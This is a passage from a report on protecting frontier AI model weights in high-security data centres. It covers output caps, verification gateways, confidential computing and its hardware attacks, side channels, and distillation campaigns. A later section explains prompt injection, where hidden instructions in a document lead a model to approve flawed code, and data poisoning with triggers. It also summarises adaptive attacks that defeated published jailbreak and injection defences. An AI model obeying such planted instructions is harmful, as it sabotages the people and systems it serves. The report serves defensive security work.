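A small site could do better by holding each answer until it passes the check, an option the team also mentions. Checking every answer would add perhaps a fifth to a third to the computing bill, judging by how much faster checking is than writing. A false alarm would then only mean generating the answer again. If one token in 10,000 were classed as dangerous, this would happen to about 5% of 500-token answers. Users of a secure inference data centre already have to accept delays, so holding answers is much more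 suitable there than for a public chatbot.

My reading of the table would favour a cap of around 4,700 tokens per second for a first system.

It allows ten times as much output as the limit without the check. If the check failed unnoticed, the thief would still need ten weeks to extract the weights.

### Recording everything that leaves

Inference verification checks only the words in an answer. It assumes that the log is accurate and that no data escapes through the timing of messages or the technical fields around them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) describes a gateway meant to meet both conditions.

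The outside inspector may represent a rival country under an AI agreement, so neither side will trust a processor that the other controls.

The gateway sits on every link between the data centre and the outside, at a point where the traffic is unencrypted. An outgoing message passes through these stages:

1. The gateway overwrites every header field that the sender could have chosen freely. Unused padding becomes zeros. Fields that must stay unpredictable for security reasons get random values, which both sides generate jointly so that neither can choose them.
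2. It holds the message briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in its timing. Sending the message afresh also removes any variations hidden in the original light signal.
3. It computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character. The inspector receives only the hash, and the operator keeps the full text.

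Later, the inspector can pick a hash and demand the text that produced it. A secure facility re-runs the request and checks that the result gives the same hash. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, let each side see what the other's equipment sends.

An SL5 operator has no foreign inspector to satisfy, so it could leave out the joint random numbers. The hashes would still be useful, because a compromised server could falsify its own log but couldn't change a hash that a separate device computed from the network traffic.

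Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if the gateway releases messages in 10-millisecond windows, an attacker could still send up to 19 bits per window by varying the number of packets. The order of packets from different users could carry much more. Keeping both the number and the order fixed would prevent most of this leakage. Faked hardware failures are harder to rule out, because a server can send information by choosing when to cut an answer short. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, they estimate that an attacker could hide fake failures among the roughly 96 real ones each day and leak about 1,000 bits a day. Leaking a large model at that rate would take millions of years, but an encryption key could leak in a few hours.

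The answers themselves are by far the largest remaining leak. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% result of Rinberg's team into about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second would leak 40 megabits per second, enough to steal an uncompressed one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully busy and the attacker controls all of the output. Even so, capping the leak at a fixed percentage offers little protection when total traffic is large enough.

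*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies a similar approach to AI agreements, using an isolated cluster, recorded traffic and random challenges. Kezins points out that the scheme would have the same weakness to prompts chosen by an attacker, because it also has to tolerate uncertain tokens.

Nobody has built the Oxford gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and other groups have already built devices that clean headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at 39 megabits per second, which is much too slow for a public service but about 25 times what an enclave would need to send 93,000 tokens per second in compact form. The gateway has no effect on data that bypasses it, and MIRI warns that this could happen even if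 every optical cable has a tap.

### Removing the variation

If honest servers always gave identical results, the verifier would accept exactly one token at each position, so the choice of token could hide log₂(1) = 0 bits. A single mismatch would then be evidence of a fault or an attack. The operator would still need the log and the trusted server, but could check fewer answers for the same confidence.

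Thinking Machines Lab showed in 2025 that much of the variation comes from batching. Its engineers rewrote the main calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and an 8-billion-weight model then gave identical output 1,000 times in a row. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this added an overhead of about 61.5%, which the developers of the serving program SGLang later cut to about 34%.

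Papers disagree on whether large services can make a model's output independent of the batch without slowing down too much. *LLM-42* (2026) calls the method a poor fit for real serving systems. In one of its tests, a single request that needed reproducible output slowed the whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating answers at full speed, then checking them and redoing only the parts that come out differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large production model whose output doesn't depend on the batch, and calls the overhead negligible. DeepSeek's engineers designed the calculations for their own model and chips, which may explain much of the difference. A slowdown matters less in an enclave where the output cap, rather than the supply of chips, limits how many answers can leave.

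Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, leaves the serving software unchanged. He finds that its output is already reproducible if the verifier knows the exact conditions of the original run, including which requests shared a batch, and if the software avoids certain operations whose order is unpredictable. He also reproduced the results of several Nvidia chips exactly by imitating their rounding in software, so the verifier doesn't need identical hardware.

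An attacker who controls the server can choose which requests to batch together. If the batch can change which of several nearly tied tokens is picked, the attacker could try several batches and keep the one that produces the token they want, and an exact re-run would confirm the result. The batch-independent method closes this gap because the batch has no effect on the answer.

The remaining risk is that the software isn't as reproducible as its developers think. *Vosti* (2026) addresses this with formal verification, proving that a request gets the same answer however the server batches it, splits up the prompt or reuses earlier work, provided the underlying calculations meet stated conditions. An inference data centre with fixed software would need to establish those conditions only once for each model and type of chip.

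## Can chips keep the weights secret while using them?

An output cap and inference verification both limit what an attacker who controls the machine holding the weights can send out. Confidential computing is meant to stop that attacker from reading the weights at all. It keeps them readable only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot access. Vendors design today's products to protect against someone who has taken over a server's software. An SL5 facility also has to plan for attackers with physical access to the hardware, and vendors don't promise protection against them.

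### One request through a protected server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties who don't fully trust each other: the model's owner, the user, and the company that runs the machines. In an SL5 facility, the developer may own both the model and the machines, but their design is still useful because an attacker who has broken into the host computer is in much the same position as an untrusted operator.

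The first four steps happen once, when the server starts, and the rest happen for every question:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads.
2. The program in the protected area creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It then gets an attestation document from the hardware, which contains the hashes and the public key. The hardware signs it with a secret built into the chip.
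3. A key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program. If they match, it uses the public key to encrypt the key that unlocks the weights, and sends the result back.
4. The protected program copies in the encrypted weights and decrypts them.
5. The user's computer checks an attestation document as well, then encrypts the question so that only the protected program can read it.
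6. The host passes the question along without being able to read it.
7. The program decrypts the question, runs the model and encrypts the answer.
8. The host passes the answer back, and the user's computer decrypts it.

Step 7 still uses readable weights. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by calculating with data while it stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size.

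*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. If the approved program has a bug, the key server will still send it the key. An attacker might start an old version with a known flaw, so the operator has to withdraw approval from every version it retires. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want each party to be able to read the source code and rebuild the program, to confirm that the approved hashes belong to that code.

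### Who holds the key?

The easiest place to put the key server is with the cloud company that hosts the model. But an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account there could change the access policy and decrypt the weights without compromising the TEE. A key server on the developer's own premises avoids this, but it requires protecting a connection and writing a difficult piece of software.

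For SL4 and above, RAND's 2024 benchmark requires the trusted execution environment (TEE) to generate the key that decrypts the weights and never release it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key server then has to run inside the TEE too. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only in the encrypted memory of a machine that must never switch off. RAND's SL5 rules also forbid any backup method for recovering a lost key, so the operator might need a new copy of the weights after a power failure. A serving site would therefore probably want several machines that can each hold the key.

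For a very dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping a separate key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. That would suit a data centre that rarely restarts its servers, but it conflicts with RAND's rule about where the key may be.

### Hiding the question and hiding the model

Confidential inference can protect the user's data, the model, or both, but each protection needs a separate design. Protecting the data means that neither the host nor the model's owner can read the questions and answers. Protecting the model means that nobody who runs or breaks into the host can read the weights.

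SL5 is mainly about hiding the weights from the host. An operator can do this and still read users' questions, by decrypting them at the entrance to the service and passing them to the TEE as plain text. This is probably the better arrangement for an SL5 site, since end-to-end encryption would also hide the questions from the operator's own monitors.

At SL4 and SL5, the weights may need to be kept secret even from the model's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the weights of a dangerous model might stay hidden from the developer's own staff from the start of training. That would require training inside a TEE, or at least destroying every unprotected copy once the protected one was ready.

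Overlapping groups of people have linked confidential computing to SL5. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report that recommended the technology. But support extends beyond these groups, as the experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step.

### What SL5 asks of an accelerator

The accelerator does most of the computing, so a TEE on the server's main processor (the CPU) is not enough. An accelerator with its own TEE can receive the weights in two ways. The CPU can decrypt them in its TEE and encrypt them again for the accelerator, or they can stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, which alone has the key. In the second arrangement, the host handles only encrypted weights, so a flaw in the CPU's protection doesn't expose them.

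Thiergart and colleagues want the second. Their draft standard asks for five things from every accelerator in a Weight Enclave:

- **A root of trust of its own.** The manufacturer builds a secret identity into each chip. The chip uses it to prove what it is and which firmware (its built-in control software) it started with. Accelerators must also check each other directly, without relying on the host to vouch for them.
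- **Memory the host cannot read.** The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host may reach. It has to shut the host out before it decrypts anything, and finish encrypting the results before it lets the host back in.
- **Encrypted links between chips.** The accelerators that share a model must encrypt everything they send one another.
- **Tamper protection.** This has to cover the computing cores and memory as well as the component that stores the keys. A chip that detects an attack might erase its secrets.
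- **Signed code only.** The rule applies to the firmware and to each small program that performs a calculation, such as multiplying two matrices.

NVIDIA's products meet some of the requirements on this list. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the company's system as combining CPU and GPU protections. Thiergart and colleagues count it as a gap that Blackwell, the current generation when they wrote, depends on the CPU's TEE for memory isolation and code checks. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

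The links between chips were another weakness. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list confidential computing on one Blackwell B200 at a time, and a protected mode for eight chips together only on the older Hopper generation. NVIDIA removed the encryption between GPUs in that eight-chip mode to improve performance, so a model too large for one chip had to send its intermediate results over readable links.

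Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's generation now in full production, closes this gap. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes a rack that protects data across its CPUs, its GPUs and the links between them, and encrypts every connection. One rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, making it NVIDIA's first TEE at the scale a frontier model needs.

The other two gaps appear to remain. NVIDIA presents the rack, including its Vera CPUs, as one protected system, so a customer still has to trust the CPU. Because NVIDIA now designs that CPU, the customer has fewer suppliers to trust but depends more on NVIDIA. The company also doesn't appear to have extended its guarantees to cover physical attacks.

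| SL5 requirement | Hopper and Blackwell | Vera Rubin | Ascend-CC (research prototype) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own root of trust | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerator controls host access to its memory | No, depends on the CPU | Apparently not | Yes |
| Encrypted links between chips | Off in Hopper's eight-chip mode | Yes | Not tested, one chip only |
| Tamper protection for cores and memory | Outside the threat model | Apparently not promised | Not tested |
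| Accelerator checks all code itself | No, depends on the CPU | Unclear | Yes, including the order of operations |

Speed is no longer a strong objection. NVIDIA measured only a small slowdown when it served the model Qwen 3.5 with protection switched on, across various numbers of users and lengths of text. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises speeds on Vera Rubin close to those without encryption. Both claims come from the vendor, but a small slowdown is plausible for large models because computation takes far longer than encrypting a few kilobytes of text.

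Outside checks are harder to get. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it worked before they could test whether data stayed protected while moving between the CPU and GPU. An SL5 developer would need much better access than the researchers had. All five requirements also depend on the manufacturer, because someone who alters a chip at the factory can bypass them all.

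### When every step is allowed

Even if every program is signed, an attacker can combine them in a harmful way, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. For example, an accelerator needs a program that copies data within its memory, and it needs to return results to the host. A compromised host that can issue commands in any order might copy part of the weights into the space for results and then request the results.

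A program can leak weights through multiplication even when it does exactly what its signature specifies. A model's layers consist largely of matrices of weights, and multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1 gives a column of that matrix.

The output cap would still slow the theft, since the host is inside the enclave too. But the weights would now be readable on an ordinary computer, where an insider could copy them to a drive.

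One remedy is to check the order of operations as well as the operations themselves. In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) built this check into an accelerator made by Huawei, where most of them worked. The model's owner encrypts the weights and programs and computes an authentication code, a kind of keyed fingerprint, over the programs in order. When the host starts a run, the accelerator first cuts off the host's access to accelerator memory. It then compares the queued tasks with the expected sequence and stops the run if the host has added, removed or reordered any. It decrypts the weights only if everything matches.

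The team did this by changing firmware and drivers, without adding hardware or trusting the CPU. On Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, the change generally added less than 0.1% to the running time. A tiny model with 125 million weights ran 16% slower on a 50-token input, because the checks have a fixed overhead that was large relative to the small amount of computation. On inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the slowdown was below 1%.

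Those results come from a single chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, answering one request at a time. A one-terabyte model would need at least 32 such chips for the weights alone, and the checks would have to cover the traffic between them. Real servers also keep adding and removing requests, which changes the sequence of tasks. The firmware would need to recognise every legitimate sequence, or the operator would have to limit the server to a few fixed patterns and accept some idle capacity. Dhar and colleagues expect larger batches to add only slightly to the overhead, but they didn't measure a busy server.

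An American developer is also unlikely to buy the chip from Huawei, especially since RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for hardware suppliers that the national security community trusts. Dhar and colleagues say the design would also work on GPUs and other accelerators that process tasks from a queue. NVIDIA or another vendor would have to adapt it, because the accelerator accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed.

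The other remedy, which needs no help from the vendor, is to fuse many kernels (the programs that run on an accelerator) into a few large ones and have the accelerator accept only those. The host then has far fewer pieces to recombine. Someone must still verify that none of the fused kernels leaks data, alone or in combination, and that each one rejects bad memory addresses, since a host that chooses where the results go could send them to the wrong place.

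Fusing kernels often makes a model faster, because intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back. But a serving team would have to write and verify its own kernels for each model design and each type of chip, instead of taking fast ones from public libraries and replacing them whenever better ones appear, as it normally would. That extra work is reasonable for an inference data centre with fixed software. In a Weight Enclave, where researchers also train models and study their internals, checking the order of tasks would probably be more practical. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either method can handle the expected work.

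### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published several practical attacks on the TEEs of server CPUs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both require an attacker to fit a small device between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail observes the encrypted data travelling to and from memory, while Battering RAM makes several memory addresses point to the same physical location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists two more, WireTap and Heracles. WireTap also intercepts memory traffic and breaks an Intel TEE, while Heracles targets AMD's.

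TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the same design decision in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted, so an observer can see when a value repeats. An older Intel TEE for consumer machines resisted such attacks because it changed the encryption with every write. Fixing the server chips would require changing the encryption circuits inside the processor, which a software update can't do.

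The damage can spread beyond the machine under attack. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail recovered a key that Intel's system relies on for attestation. An attacker with such a key could make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one, and a key server that accepted the false attestation would send it the key that decrypts the weights. In an SL5 facility, the attacker would first have to reach the key server across the air gap. The operator could also have the key server accept only the chips installed on site, so that an attestation key taken from a chip bought elsewhere would be useless.

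In partial response, AMD's firmware now checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory and includes the result in the attestation. This countered an earlier attack, BadRAM, but a later low-cost device evaded start-up checks of this kind. AMD otherwise treats physical attacks as outside its TEE's scope. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the new attacks confirm this boundary. That fairly describes what AMD promised its customers, but it doesn't help an SL5 developer, because under RAND's 2024 benchmark, a TEE qualifies only if it protects against physical attack.

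Physical security can make up for some of this. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, since somebody has to install the device. At an SL5 site, that person would have to get past armed guards and a rule against working alone, and the device would have to go unnoticed during frequent inspections. An attacker is more likely to succeed with a memory module altered before delivery. The accelerator's own memory may hold unencrypted data, but it is harder to reach because it is usually in the same package as the chip, with no slot where a device could be inserted.

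Guards can't stop software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors without physical access. The attack used a flaw in how the chip's security processor decrypts its firmware, then a second flaw to read secrets fixed in the hardware. As the title suggests, such a machine can present proof that its firmware is up to date and still be insecure.

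In mid-2024, RAND's experts called GPU confidential computing promising but not ready for production. Vendors have since made it fast and extended it to a whole rack, but the attacks have shown that it still lacks physical protection. For SL5, it is best to count it as one of the eight independent layers. It adds a barrier against a remote attacker who has taken over the host, but it can't replace the output cap or the guards.

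### Time and size

Even when a TEE keeps its contents encrypted, its behaviour can leak information. These unintended leaks are called side channels. As defences, RAND asks for "constant inference time" and for noise and delays on outside connections.

The phrase sounds stricter than it is. RAND means only that the running time must not depend on the values of the weights, so a long prompt may still take longer than a short one. Ordinary matrix multiplication comes close to this already, since the accelerator does the same number of steps whatever the numbers are. Several techniques that make modern servers fast do not:

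- In mixture-of-experts models, the choice of parts for each token depends on the weights. Some parts get more work than others, which changes the timing. The simplest cure is to run every part every time. In a model that uses eight of 128 experts per token, that means 16 times as much computing in those layers.
- Some servers let a small model draft several tokens and have the large one check them together. The time saved depends on how often the large model agrees, so the operator would have to give up this shortcut.
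- The model itself decides when an answer is finished, so even the length of an answer depends on the weights.

The last point reduces the efficiency of batching the most. A server normally starts a new request as soon as another finishes. It could hide this timing by running each batch for a fixed period, long enough for the longest permitted answer. If the limit were 2,000 tokens and the average answer had 500, this would waste three-quarters of the capacity.

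It would be much cheaper to let the computing time vary and release the answers on a fixed schedule, as a secure inference data centre could do anyway. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer would be ready after 10 seconds and might be held until the 40th, but the accelerators could work on something else in the meantime. Users would wait longer, but the operator would lose almost no capacity. The schedule hides the computing time only from people outside the enclave. Anyone who could measure the chips' activity directly would still see it, so the building has to keep such people out. RAND doesn't estimate what constant inference time would cost, but a fixed release schedule seems to serve most of the same purpose.

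Message size is also a side channel, because encryption hides a message's content but not its length. When a chatbot shows its answer word by word, the size of each encrypted packet can reveal the length of each token, and an eavesdropper can use these lengths to make good guesses about the text. This threatens the user's privacy more than the secrecy of the weights. Sending the whole answer at once hides the individual token lengths, and padding every answer to a standard size hides the total length. A device placed after the output cap should add the padding. Otherwise the padding would count toward the cap, and padding 500-token answers to 2,000 tokens would cut the number of answers allowed to a quarter.

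### Power, sound and radio waves

A chip also leaks information about what it is computing through its power draw and the weak radio signals its circuits emit. RAND's catalogue of attacks cites researchers who recovered an encryption key from the sounds a computer made, and others who turned memory modules into Wi-Fi transmitters. The second attack is more worrying for an air-gapped site because malicious software can send signals deliberately, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on accidental leaks. Such channels are usually slow, so they are a greater threat to encryption keys than to a terabyte of weights.

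The US government calls protection against this kind of leak TEMPEST. For SL4, RAND asks only for simple precautions, such as keeping the machines away from windows and thin walls and keeping untrusted devices out of the room. Thiergart and colleagues want much more for SL5, where their Red Zones need shielding against radio signals and separate equipment that smooths the power supply so that nobody can read activity from the power lines. Racks that run covered models get a second, shielded enclosure built to a US National Security Agency specification. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone need a hardened conduit or an alarm, even if the traffic is encrypted.

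This shielding is hard to combine with a modern data centre because a rack of 72 GPUs needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, and every cable and pipe that enters the shield is a possible gap in it. The draft leaves open whether the racks have to meet the full specification or a weaker one, and whether separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression.

### The sealed device RAND wanted

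In 2024, RAND proposed solving most of these problems with its tamper-proof serving device, modelled on banks' hardware security modules. The device would run the model and could perhaps fine-tune it within tight limits. The hardware would enforce those limits, because RAND didn't want to rely on signed code alone.

RAND considered this proposal far more robust than its others. No person or group could access the weights except through a few fixed operations, and administrators would have fewer settings to get wrong. A developer could also load the model onto the sealed device inside its isolated network, then take the device elsewhere and serve the model without exposing a readable copy. The device would still not prevent distillation.

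Nobody appears to have announced such a device since RAND proposed it. Vera Rubin has the right scale, but it runs whatever software its owner loads. Ascend-CC is closer to RAND's idea because it runs only an approved sequence of operations, but it enforces this in firmware on one small chip.

Size is probably the main obstacle. A bank's module protects a few short keys and can fit in a small sealed box, while a frontier model needs dozens of accelerators, plus power, cooling and fast links between them. No standard enclosure was designed for a rack that uses as much electricity as a street of houses. RAND asks for a state-of-the-art enclosure and cites "Security Level 6" of the American standard for such modules, but that standard has only four levels.

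Tamper protection is also harder to manage at this scale. A bank's module can erase its key at the first sign of interference, and the bank can load a backup into another module. An inference device that did the same would have to wipe every readable copy of the weights from its accelerators, and a false alarm would take the model offline until someone brought a new copy. Less sensitive sensors would cause fewer false alarms but might miss a careful attacker. The operator would also have to either open the device to replace broken accelerators or leave them inside and gradually lose capacity.

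## Can prompts be let in and answers let out safely?

The sealed device that RAND proposed would hide the weights, but the model inside would still have to read and answer its users' text. An air gap blocks attacks over a network, but it doesn't block a harmful document that an employee has permission to bring in, or stop a rival from training a copy on answers that a user has permission to take out. Filters help with both problems, but determined attackers have got past most of the input filters and similar defences that researchers have tested. An SL5 site therefore also has to limit what a successful attack could achieve.

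### How a document can attack a model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, so vetting users reduces the danger.

Vetting helps much less against prompt injection, because a loyal analyst can deliver the attack without knowing it. The attacker hides instructions in material that someone else will give the model, such as a report or a web page. A language model receives its user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow instructions in the document as if the user had written them.

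Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips examples into data that the developer will use for training. The finished model may then behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. If a data centre only runs finished models, any poisoning is already in the weights when they arrive.

On an ordinary computer, an attacker might inject an instruction for the model to send them private files. That is hard to do from a sealed network, so sabotage is the more practical aim. If a developer uses an AI model to review software before importing it, an attacker could plant a flaw in a public software library, along with text designed to make the model approve it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who targets both software and training data could do more damage, for example by training the model to overlook the flaw.

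### The staging area

The SL5 draft treats such content as malicious code, and sets out a procedure for everything that comes from outside:

1. The data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
2. Automatic detectors examine it, whatever its intended use. They have to cover text, images, audio, video, code and structured data, with stricter settings for riskier material such as training data.
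3. Data that passes may enter the internal systems.
4. Data that the detectors flag, or can't process, goes into quarantine.
5. People review the quarantined data and decide whether to admit it. The company may have them review all of it or only a sample.
6. The company keeps examples of the attacks it finds and records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can scan old data again when detectors improve.

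The draft's detailed rule requires human review only for quarantined data, although its overview could be read as requiring it for everything. An attack that the detector misses therefore enters without human review. Scanning again later is useful for a stored dataset, but it comes too late for a prompt the model has already answered.

### How many documents can people check?

False alarms and the number of reviewers together limit how much can come in each day. If reviewers check everything in quarantine, the daily limit is

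N = R × m / f

where R is the number of reviewers, m is the number of documents each can check in a day, and f is the share of harmless documents that the detector flags. Suppose the site has ten reviewers who spend 12 minutes on each document. In an eight-hour day, they can check 400.

| Harmless documents flagged | Daily intake with ten reviewers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 |
| 1% | 40,000 |
| 0.38% | 105,000 |
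| 0.1% | 400,000 |

Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for an SL5 staging area, so the two lower rates come from filters built for other purposes. Anthropic's first large jailbreak filter raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points in early 2025, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate of a newer filter against distillation below 0.1%.

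If 2,000 people in a government office asked 50 questions each, a detector that flags 0.38% of prompts would hold back 380 of the 100,000. Ten reviewers could just about handle that many, but they would need clearance to read the agency's secrets, and the people whose prompts were held back might wait hours for an answer.

There is far too much training data for people to check. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector would wrongly flag about a million documents in a dataset of a billion, enough to occupy the ten reviewers for ten years. The developer would have to review a sample, as the draft allows, or discard everything the detector flags. Discarding a thousandth of a training set probably does little harm, unless the detector keeps removing the same kind of useful material, such as articles about computer security.

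Real attacks would also be rare among the false alarms. If one document in 100,000 is malicious and the detector flags 1% of harmless ones, reviewers see about 1,000 harmless documents for every attack. They would find it hard to stay alert, and a well-made poisoned example may look harmless even to a careful reader.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

Thiergart and colleagues, who concede that screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, aren't certain that the necessary breakthroughs will come.

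The best measurements support their caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences' designers had mostly tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, repeatedly scoring the results and revising the most promising versions. Some of the attackers were programs and others were people, including more than 500 participants in an online competition.

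Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence against prompt injection marks the trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, standard attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept adapting succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The human participants also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

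Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power, which is a fair assumption for a state with a billion-dollar budget. But their method also requires an attacker to see how each attempt turned out before improving it. Someone who slips a document into a staging area from outside may never find out what happened to it, and would then have to practise on a similar model or a stolen copy of the detector. An SL5 developer should therefore keep its detector secret and avoid telling senders why it rejected something. This should make an attack harder, though the study doesn't show by how much. An attacker with a spy among the approved users would still be able to see how each attempt turned out.

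Progress against jailbreaks is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage filter. A probe that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger filter, which reads both the prompts and the answers. This adds about 1% to the compute required, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. At publication, testers had not found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden requests. But Anthropic built these filters mainly to block dangerous knowledge, such as help with chemical weapons. An injected instruction to approve code would be much harder to recognise because it contains no such knowledge.

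The probe would also have to run inside the Weight Enclave, because it reads the covered model's internal activity. It can't replace the staging area, but it could provide a second check on documents that have passed through it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires only a large collection of the model's answers, not access to its weights. Distillers can target particular skills by choosing their prompts, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out. The quality of the copy depends partly on how many answers they collect and how much computing power they have for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

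Encrypting the weights doesn't help against distillation, because the model must still give readable answers to be useful. Inference verification doesn't help either, because a distiller wants the model's genuine answers.

AI companies have documented very large cases of this. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a digest of press coverage, attributes nearly ten times as many exchanges to a single later campaign by Alibaba. In July, OpenAI found a smaller campaign that targeted its models' hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded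 a campaign*.

The last column of the table shows how long the same number of answers would take to leave an enclave under the stricter output cap of 470 tokens per second, if each answer were 1,000 tokens long and there were no other users.

| Campaign | Target | Exchanges | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People linked to Moonshot AI and possibly others, 24–25 July 2026 | OpenAI models | 16,000 attempts | 9 hours |
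| DeepSeek | Claude | 150,000 | 4 days |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | 3.4 million | 12 weeks |
| MiniMax | Claude | 13 million | 11 months |
| Alibaba | Claude | 151 million | 10 years |

A strict cap would therefore slow the largest campaigns considerably, but a small campaign aimed at a few skills could finish within days. If the operator relied on inference verification to raise the cap to 93,000 tokens per second, even MiniMax's 13 million answers could leave in under two days.

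The companies that gave these accounts have a commercial interest in stopping their competitors, but the US government supports their claims. NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot has denied that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. The number of exchanges shows how much material a company collected, but not how much that material contributed to its model's ability.

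### What the companies have tried

The first defence is to look for patterns across many requests, because a single request can look innocent. Anthropic saw variations of one prompt, which asked for a careful data analysis, arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Banning accounts has a limited effect because the services that resell access quickly replace them. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of ordinary customers. The distillers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

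Companies have since concentrated on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This reasoning is especially valuable for training, and companies normally hide it from users. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators in the July campaign manipulated the models into revealing it, without breaking any encryption.

Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new measures had cut the amount of reasoning distillers stole by around 90 to 99%. The company restricts how reasoning can move between accounts, blocks suspicious requests with a two-stage filter, and bans or limits persistent offenders. It also charges for some blocked requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that legitimate customers sometimes pay for blocked requests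 too, and that Anthropic gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Anthropic doesn't know how long the measures will keep working, and distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers, which the reported reduction doesn't cover.

OpenAI has published the clearest test of such defences against adaptive attack, using six attacking models that adjusted their approach as they went. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that they recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the rate was 0.2%. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

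That result is far better than any of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* achieved, but the attackers in OpenAI's test were programs. In the earlier study, human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried. Hidden reasoning is also easier to protect than a model's judgement, because the defender knows exactly which text must not get out.

Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) investigates rewriting a model's reasoning so that a student model learns less from it, or so that it carries a watermark. The three US agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. That could be dangerous in a government service, because an intelligence analyst who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without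 knowing it.

### How the risk differs between users

| | Developer's own staff | Closed group | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
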